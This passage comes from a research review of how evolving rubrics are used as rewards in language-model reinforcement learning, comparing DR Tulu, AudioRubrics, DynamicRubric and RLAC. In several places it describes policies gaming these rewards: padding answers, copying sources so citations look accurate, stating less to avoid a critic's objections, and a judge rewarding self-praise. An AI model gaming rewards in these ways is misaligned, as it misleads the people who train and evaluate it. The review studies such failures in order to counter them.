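| Plus comparisons with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The largest gain over the fixed list, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. After that adjustment, the fixed general requirements did about as well as comparisons with the previous step. On the held-out points, single answers by the original model were nearly as good a source of points as comparisons. The Arena-Hard results are the clearest evidence for comparing answers. No baseline uses a list of points drawn from comparisons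 just once, before training, so the results don't show how much of the gain depends on renewing the points.

On expert science and mathematics prompts, the held-out score was 39.2 with the fixed list, and comparisons with the previous step raised it to 41.5. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

Many of the new points required evidence or practicality. Others, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", penalized padding. Padding is a real fault, but an empty answer would satisfy that point.

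### A permanent core with a changing remainder

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports with citations. For most questions, GPT-4.1 wrote the first points from documents found by web search, and these points stayed in use throughout training.

At every step, GPT-4.1 also read the policy's new answers, their search results and the current list, and then added points. Some rewarded a strength or a newly found fact that the list lacked. Others penalised bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. After the judge had scored the answers, the method dropped every added point on which all the answers scored the same. It ranked the remaining added points by the standard deviation of their scores and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to a fixed limit.

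Training without the added evaluation points lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points. The gap widened during training, as one would expect if the permanent evaluation points were becoming less useful. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so adding evaluation points probably explains only a modest part of the improvement.

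The source of the permanent points mattered about as much. In shorter runs with fixed lists, the average was 54.8 with general criteria, 55.6 with points a model wrote without searching, and 56.7 with points based on a search. A weaker model could also write the points. When Qwen3-8B, the starting model for training, both wrote the points and judged the answers, the policy reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

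### Letting every point expire

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioRubrics, a method for training a model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. The method has no permanent points. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the recording and writes one point for each of several aspects of a good answer, such as whether the reasoning is based on audible evidence.

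Each time the question comes up in training, Gemini reads eight new answers, proposes more points, and judges the answers on both old and new points. The method discards every point on which all eight answers get the same verdict and keeps a set number of the points whose verdicts vary most. Gemini then assigns new weights to these points, which carry over to the next time the question comes up. Other parts of the reward stay fixed. The policy always gets credit for the right final answer and the required format, and a penalty on long reasoning offsets the incentive to meet more points by writing more.

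The nearest comparison with fixed criteria is CESAR, an earlier method that used the same source of training data. AudioRubrics scored 65.9 against CESAR's 64.2 on MMSU, a test of spoken language, and 78.0 against 77.1 on MMAU, which also covers music and other sounds. But CESAR's criteria are also not specific to each recording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of renewing criteria. On MMSU, AudioRubrics was 4.3 points ahead on perception questions and slightly behind on reasoning, which suggests that basing the criteria on the recording may have mattered more than renewing them.

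The rule for discarding points also drops them too soon. At a pass rate of 90%, all eight verdicts agree 43% of the time, so the rule can drop a point after one group in which every answer happens to pass, even though one answer in ten still fails it. The rule also drops a point that every answer fails, even if the policy could have learned to meet it later.

### Training the model that writes the points

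DynamicRubric, from *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), writes a new list for each answer group and trains the model that writes it. The judge doesn't change. In each round, the writer first trains on answers from the current policy, and then the policy trains on the updated writer's lists. Part of the writer's reward is for separating the answers:

R = Σ wₖvₖ(1 − vₖ) / Σ wₖ

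Here vₖ is the share of answers that meet point k. A point that every answer meets scores 0, and one that half of them meet scores 0.25. Reversing every verdict would leave R unchanged, so R doesn't show whether the better answers are the ones that pass. R can also score a noisy point above a reliable one. If the judge effectively tosses a coin on a vague point, vₖ(1 − vₖ) averages 0.22 in groups of eight answers, while a reliable point that separates two answers from six scores only 0.19. Keeping the points with the highest standard deviation, as *DR Tulu* and AudioRubrics do, has the same weakness.

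DynamicRubric therefore adds a second reward based on seven existing answers to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst. The writer bases its points on the current policy's answers, without seeing the ranked ones. The judge then scores the ranked answers on those points, and the writer gets a higher reward if the total scores reproduce the ranking. On six tests of choosing the best answer, the writer averaged 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranking reward and 52.7% without the reward for separation.

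With these lists, a Qwen3-8B policy won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 21.0% on Arena-Hard 2. Fixed lists written by a 235-billion-parameter model from the prompts alone led to 58.5% and 15.7%. The advantage was larger when GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons than when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. But the larger model had no special training in writing lists and was given no answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change.

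A follow-up experiment better isolates the effect of renewing the points. After one round, the researchers continued training the policy with either the same writer or one retrained on the policy's latest answers. The retrained writer led to larger gains on all four benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence that points should be updated as the policy changes, though the retrained writer also received an extra round of training. More training on the original policy's answers could make the writer worse.

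One question asks for the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence, and the wrong answer assumes an implausibly fast rotation. The untrained writer's points rewarded features such as step-by-step reasoning and the right formula, and both answers scored 15. With the trained writer's points, the right answer scored 53 and the wrong one 24. Those points reward an answer for stating its values and approximations, but none of the published ones gives a plausible speed of rotation, and the writer's instructions discourage points that need outside facts. A wrong answer that showed more of its working might therefore have scored higher than the right one.

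Training with DynamicRubric took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as training with a simple rule-based reward, and training with fixed lists took 2.5 times as many, not counting the work of writing the lists. WeChat now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in its search service. In a live test, this model did significantly better than the previous one on usage measures, but the paper gives no figures. The test didn't include a model trained with fixed lists.

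How often the writer should change isn't settled. *EvoRubrics* updates it within every step and argues that updating once per pass through the data is too slow. Another method, EvoLM, alternates between 50-step phases for the policy and for the writer, according to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*.

### Checking one likely error instead of a list

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids writing a list of points by testing each answer on the requirement it is most likely to fail, since an answer meets every possible requirement only if it meets that one. A second model, the critic, reads the answer and names one likely error, and an outside checker tests whether the error is real. The critic earns 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the policy earns the opposite score. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new errors as the policy improves.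 For the ice answers, a good critic would pick out the claim that most solids float on their own liquid.

In one test, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, which the checker compared with Wikipedia. The critic method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% using 438,949 checks.

Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes test cases, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned to avoid them. When the critic kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. Final scores on HumanEval, a small programming benchmark, were 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of about two problems.

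The critic used for the biographies also has a weakness. It can only object to what an answer states, so the policy can avoid objections by saying less. With Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to slightly higher accuracy than the trained one, 82.5% against 81.7%, but the policy wrote only 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. A list of points can give credit for facts that an answer should include.

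The method also depends on its checker. When random labels replaced the checker's results, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Wikipedia works well for checking facts, and test runs work well for checking code, but there is no comparable way to check whether a story is moving. A judge model would have to decide, and it would make the same kinds of errors it usually makes.

### What a changing list costs

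Rewards from different dates are not on the same scale. In the ice example, the average reward falls from 1.0 to 0.9 when the point about other solids is added, even though the answers are the same. GRPO still works, because it compares only answers that the judge scored with the same list. But a developer can no longer use the reward curve to measure progress. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark results.

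A policy can also stop doing what a discarded point used to enforce, such as mentioning density in the ice answers. Keeping such a point requires only the judge calls to check it, which is worthwhile if it guards against a serious fault.

Points drawn from comparing the policy's own answers can miss something that none of them mentions, such as the lattice. Rezaei and colleagues even tell their writer not to add criteria from its own knowledge. Search results (*DR Tulu*) or answers from stronger models (*Chasing the Tail*) can supply the missing points.

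A fault that all the answers share is just as hard to correct. If every answer copies from its sources, the writer may notice and add a penalty, but all the answers get the same verdict, so the penalty has no effect and the next round of pruning removes it. Comparing the policy's answers with the original model's would at least show that the policy has started copying, but the policy can't learn to stop until one of its answers doesn't copy.

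Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator when the list of points and the policy change together. For example, a judge might give higher scores to answers that contain self-praise, and a writer looking for what distinguishes the high-scoring answers could then turn self-praise into a point.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A permanent core is the most common protection, but its value is still unmeasured. Rezaei and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both tested the effect of removing the changing points, but neither group tested removing the core. DynamicRubric did test its ranked answers this way. They improved the writer's average by 1.2 points, but the test didn't compare policies trained with and without them.

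A fixed outside evaluation makes progress measurable again. Rezaei and colleagues scored the policy ten times in each pass through the data, on held-out prompts with human-written points that never changed. The policies trained with renewed lists stayed ahead of the one trained on the fixed list. This kind of evaluation can reveal forgetting, but like any fixed list, it misses problems its points don't cover. None of these comparisons measured the exploitation rate, so it is unknown whether renewed lists reduce false credit or only move it to new points.

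Developers could also retire points instead of deleting them, and occasionally check them on a small sample of answers. If the share of answers that meet a retired point has fallen from 100% to 80%, a sample of 20 answers will contain at least one failure 99% of the time. Developers can then return the point to the list. This would take little extra evaluation, but no published work has tested it in any of the methods described here.
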